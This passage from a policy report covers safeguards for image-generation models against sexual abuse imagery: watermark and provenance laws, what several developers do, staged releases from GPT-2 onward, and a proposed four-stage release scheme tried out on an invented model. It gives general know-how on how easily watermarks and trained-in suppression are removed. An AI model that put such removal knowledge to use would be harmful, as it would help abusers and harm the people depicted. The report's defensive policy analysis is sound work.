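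This duty is much easier to check than a ban on models that can produce abuse. A site could generate a picture of a teapot and look for the mark, without risking an illegal image. But a model could pass this test because separate code adds the mark by default, and a user could leave that code out. The duty will do more to encourage lasting marks if the authorities also ask how hard they are to remove. The word "knowingly" may also limit the duty's effect, since a site that never tests its models knows less about them than one that does.

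The 2025 amendments set a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers and large online platforms, but the bill does not apply that rule to sites that host models. A hosting site might therefore face a fairly small penalty for each unmarked model, although the total could still be large if it hosts thousands of them.

From January 2027, large social media platforms and search engines must also detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard and show users what it contains, and they must not knowingly strip it from pictures. This should make metadata more useful for honest users, whose pictures often lose it when they post them, but it won't help with pictures that never had any.

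### What three developers do

Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs have all signed the section of the EU code for developers. Their practice differs mainly because only Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of leading image models:

| Developer | Marks on pictures from hosted services | Marks and published image weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind | The Nano Banana models are hosted only |
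| OpenAI | C2PA metadata and SynthID | The ChatGPT Images models are hosted only |
| Black Forest Labs | Provenance metadata | Links to C2PA, to help other developers add metadata |

OpenAI adds a SynthID watermark to pictures made with Images 2.5 through ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API. It also adds metadata because it believes no single method is sufficient. Users of these services can't turn off the watermark or the metadata before receiving the picture, though later copying may remove the metadata.

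In February 2026, Black Forest Labs said that it added metadata on its hosted services but left this to other developers when they used its open weights. In its account of the FLUX.2 safeguards, the company mentions no watermark in the weights, though it had trained other protections into them. It has since signed the code, which commits it to adding both a watermark and metadata on the systems it provides in the EU, but not to building a watermark into a model it publishes without such a system.

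Several other companies whose models appear in the evidence on misuse, including Alibaba, Stability AI and xAI, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. They can comply by other means, but regulators will have to assess those measures one by one.

An open-weight developer could do more at modest cost. Fernandez and colleagues added their mark with only a minute of fine-tuning, so the larger expenses would be testing it and keeping a detector available. Anyone determined to remove the mark could do so. But if a nudification website used the model unaltered, every picture it produced would carry the mark, and investigators could trace those pictures to the model even after the site closed.

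## What a staged release of image weights could look like

A developer can only build lasting safeguards, such as a watermark or a data filter, into an open-weight model before publishing the weights. Staged release, which widens access in steps, gives the developer a chance to find mistakes while it can still correct them. Developers have released models in stages since 2019, but they have rarely announced conditions in advance.

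### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a 124-million-parameter version because it feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk.

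OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest model first. That order suits image models badly, because small ones can be good enough for abuse and are the easiest to run at home. Staging by access is more useful. In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described six levels of access: fully closed, gradual release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. A developer can move through these levels and stop if it finds a problem.

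### Stable Diffusion's research stage

Stability AI announced the "first stage" of Stable Diffusion's release on August 10, 2022. Researchers could request the weights, while more than 10,000 beta testers used a hosted version. The company published the weights for everyone twelve days later, on August 22. They had already leaked by then. TechCrunch reported that they appeared on the forum 4chan, where some users used them to make sexual images of celebrities.

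Researchers had only twelve days to retrain the model and report what they found, and Stability AI did not say what finding would stop the public release. A longer stage might have helped, because the method for teaching a model one person's appearance came out within weeks, and researchers with access could have tried it on Stable Diffusion before the public did. But the leak suggests that a longer stage would also have needed much tighter control of the files.

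### What developers report

Few developers report staging their releases. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of staged release for any of the ten open-weight video models they reviewed. Nvidia gave the most detailed account of testing, with at least a paragraph on attempts to elicit sexual content and CSAM from its Cosmos models.

Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the technical reports and model cards of ten language models and six image or video models.

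These gaps are weak evidence of what developers did. For Stable Diffusion 1, Casper and colleagues reviewed a 2021 research paper that predates the research stage. For FLUX, they reviewed the report on FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model that Black Forest Labs did release in stages. In May 2025 the company opened hosted versions to the public and gave the downloadable version only to private testers, partly to test its safety. It published the weights four weeks later. Developers may therefore stage releases more often than they report, but outsiders learn little from a stage if nobody publishes its results.

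### Three recent releases

Three recent open-weight releases differed mainly in how much testing their developers described:

| Release | Licence for the public weights | How access began | Safeguards described |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Non-commercial for three models, Apache 2.0 for two | Weights followed outside testing of each model | Filtered data, suppression, separate filters |
| Ideogram 4 | Non-commercial | Weights and API on the same day | Filtered data, suppression, separate filters |
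| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Non-commercial research and evaluation | Anyone could download the weights without requesting access | The paper's data section covers watermarks, image quality and captions, but not sexual images |

Black Forest Labs came closest to a real testing stage, because it chose the licences for FLUX.2 after seeing Cinder's results. But in its account, the company doesn't specify any result that would have stopped a release.

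Ideogram (2026) released its model through its API and as downloadable weights on the same day, June 3, so it could not first learn from public use of the hosted version. Ideogram's *Safety* describes filters for requests and finished pictures, but they run only if the user sets up an account with an outside moderation service. *Safety* gives no test results. The press release advertises a commercial licence, but according to Ideogram's licensing page, the public weights are a compressed version under a non-commercial agreement.

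On its model card, Ideogram (2026) tells users to log in to Hugging Face and accept the licence before downloading. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for open models, has republished an unmodified copy that requires neither step. Ideogram allows redistribution on certain conditions, so this was not necessarily a leak. But Ideogram's gate does not create a research stage, because anyone can pass it and others may republish the files.

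Nvidia released Nemotron-Labs-Image without even that kind of gate. Its recommended setup needs four data-centre graphics processors, which will keep most home users from running it until someone makes a smaller version. According to *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, Nvidia trained the model to edit supplied pictures but had not evaluated its editing, the ability that matters most for nudification. Faisal reports that Nvidia is holding back other parts of the system until it gets legal clearance, so it can evidently delay a release when it sees a reason to.

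Hosting a model while also releasing its weights does not make the release staged. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs Diffusion Image*, a public demonstration of an earlier model, has filters that users cannot disable. But NVIDIA's *NL Diffusion Image* (2026) offers that model's weights for download, and the filters don't apply to downloaded copies.

### A scheme with four stages

A stricter scheme would set the conditions before testing begins. The thresholds in this one are illustrative, because nobody has established which values would work best. The "bare model" is the model without a hosted service's filters, and the "baseline" is the most misusable open model already available.

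| Stage | Evidence needed to pass | Who judges | What halts the release | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal and outside testing | No known abuse images in the data. The bare model fails on at most 2% of abusive test requests, and at most a tenth as often as the baseline. Restoring a removed ability takes at least 500 steps of fine-tuning | An outside tester that publishes its results | Missing any threshold | Everything, including the training |
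| 2. Hosted access with monitoring, for 12 weeks | The bare model meets the 2% limit on new tests based on abuse that customers attempted | An independent panel | A new form of abuse that the bare model allows too often | Access and faults in the model, but not harm already done |
| 3. Weights for vetted researchers, for 8 weeks | Independent teams also need at least 500 steps. The altered model is no better for abuse than altered versions of the baseline | The same panel | Faster restoration, or a clearly better tool for abuse | Researchers' permission to use the model, but not leaked copies |
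| 4. Public weights | The earlier results are public and the developer has fixed the faults they revealed | The developer, after the panel publishes its opinion | An unresolved fault, or a serious new one after release | Future downloads from sites that cooperate |

The panel could include a child-protection organisation, a group that supports victims of non-consensual intimate imagery, and researchers who use open models. The developer should pay for the outside tester but not choose it alone, because a tester that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

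The comparison with the baseline estimates the model's marginal risk. The fixed 2% limit is also necessary because, without it, one careless release would lower the standard for every later model.

The threshold of 500 steps is low because current methods are weak. Casper and colleagues write that the best of the language models built to resist alteration withstand only several hundred steps when outsiders test them, and that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A much higher threshold might block the release of every capable open-weight model, but 500 steps will deter only people with little skill or patience.

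The law also limits testing in the first stage. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes testing before release "to the extent legally permissible". Testers should therefore report which risks they could test only indirectly.

### An invented release

Suppose a small company has trained Heron, an invented 8-billion-parameter model that generates and edits realistic photographs. An outside tester tries 2,000 abusive requests, half of them edits to photographs of invented people. The baseline fails on 600 of them, or 30%. Heron fails on 90, or 4.5%, which is above both the 2% limit and a tenth of the baseline's rate (3%).

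The company trains Heron further to suppress sexual images, and failures fall to 24, or 1.2%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%, which is still low enough to pass. The tester then fine-tunes Heron on pictures of consenting adult performers and needs 900 steps to restore its ability to depict nudity.

Heron then opens as a hosted service with filters. Over 12 weeks, the filters flag 3,000 attempts to sexualise people in photographs. Staff notice that many of the users behind these attempts make a series of small edits, which the original test did not cover. The tester writes 1,000 new tests of this kind, using invented people, and runs them on the model without filters. The model fails 140 of them (14%), and the panel halts the release.

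The company fixes the fault for all its customers at once. Failures on the new tests fall to nine, or 0.9%, with a plausible upper limit of 1.7%. Because the fix changed the weights, the tester repeats the original tests and the fine-tuning, and Heron passes again.

Twenty research teams then receive the weights. One restores the suppressed ability in 350 steps with a method the tester had not tried, so the panel halts the release again. After the model is trained further, the same team needs 600 steps.

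The panel also needs to know whether an altered Heron would be more useful to abusers than what they already have. Reviewers compare ordinary, clothed portraits of consenting volunteers, made with altered versions of Heron and of the baseline. They choose Heron's as the better likeness in 208 of 400 pairs, or 52%, which is not a clear difference given a margin of error of about five percentage points. The teams also find that Heron needs no fewer photographs of a person than the baseline and makes edits no easier, so the panel supports publication.

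If the reviewers had preferred Heron in 70% of pairs, the panel should have objected even if restoring the ability took 5,000 steps, because one skilled person could do that work and upload a better tool for everyone else. Thorn would then have the company offer Heron only as a hosted service, unless the company could fix the problem.

The process might take seven months, including time for corrections. At ten seconds each, 600 steps take 100 minutes, so somebody may well alter Heron soon after its release. Even so, the company has corrected a serious fault before anyone could keep the faulty version, and it has some evidence that altered copies would add little to existing abuse.

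### Leaks

The research stage is the easiest to defeat. Stable Diffusion leaked at this stage, and so did Meta's first LLaMA language model in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. If each team independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 teams and 87% with 200.

A developer should assume that the weights will leak. It should therefore share them only after fixing every serious fault found in testing and hosted use, and should start with a small number of teams. Putting a different watermark signature in each team's copy could help trace a leak, but could not reverse it.

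Researchers could also work on the developer's computers, or use what Casper and colleagues call split deployment, which keeps part of the model on a server. A diffusion model split this way would have to exchange data with the server at every step, which would make it slow. Attackers can also reconstruct small hidden parts of a model, and nobody knows how much a developer would have to withhold to prevent this. Supervised access on the developer's computers is safer for the first few weeks, although it makes some independent research harder.

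### What hosted use can predict

People behave differently when a company can see their requests. Organised offenders avoid hosted services, so they might still want to use Heron even if 12 weeks of hosting revealed little misuse. Hosted users also cannot alter the weights unless the company offers fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues suggest offering fine-tuning through an API as an intermediate step. They expect the developer to leave the training data unrestricted so that the developer can observe realistic misuse. Leaving it unrestricted is unacceptable when the misuse involves sexual abuse images, because the developer would be helping customers train on illegal material. The developer would have to block such attempts, and abusers would then start to disguise them.

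Hosted access is still useful for discovering methods that testers had not imagined, as with the small edits to Heron, but it is a poor way to predict how often people will abuse public weights. The panel should therefore judge the bare model on new tests, and never pass it just because the hosted service had a low rate of abuse.

### Small developers

These stages would be hardest for academics and small companies to afford, although the testing need not be very expensive. If two people each spent 30 seconds judging each of 2,000 pictures, the work would take about 33 hours in total. Running a monitored public service for 12 weeks is a much heavier burden for a university group.

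A fair scheme would exempt models that plainly add little risk, such as one that draws only maps. Academic groups with riskier models could skip the hosted stage if they used tests that larger companies had developed from their customers' attempts at misuse. A publicly funded laboratory could run these tests and the fine-tuning. Small developers would still face delays, but they would not need their own moderation staff.

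### Competitors who skip stages

OpenAI's delay did not stop others from building similar models. In August 2019, two researchers published a replication of the full GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Image developers face even more competition. Faisal reports that Ant Group, a Chinese company, published an open-weight image model under the permissive MIT licence in the same week as Nvidia's release.

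A voluntary scheme would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Model-sharing sites could reduce that disadvantage by requiring test results before they host any new photorealistic base model, whoever made it. Regulators could ask for the same results when deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Some developers would still publish elsewhere, but they would lose many ordinary users.

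If a competitor publishes a model that is easier to misuse, the panel should update the baseline. A careful developer might then have a good case for a shorter research stage, because its model would add less risk. The model would still have to meet the 2% limit.

### Stages that never end

A release described as staged can also end up closed. After releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020 and never published its weights. A panel that is blamed for harmful releases but not for delaying useful ones will tend to ask for more tests. While the weights are withheld, researchers cannot study the model independently and illustrators cannot keep a version of their own.

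The panel could have 30 days after each stage to object. To object, it would have to name the threshold the model had missed and the evidence that would change its decision. If it missed the deadline, the model would move to the next stage. The developer could appeal to a different group of reviewers. The panel could not add new thresholds partway through unless testing had revealed a new kind of serious harm.

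A company could still keep its model closed for commercial reasons. But if it advertised a staged release, it should publish a date for each decision and say publicly if it no longer intended to release the weights.
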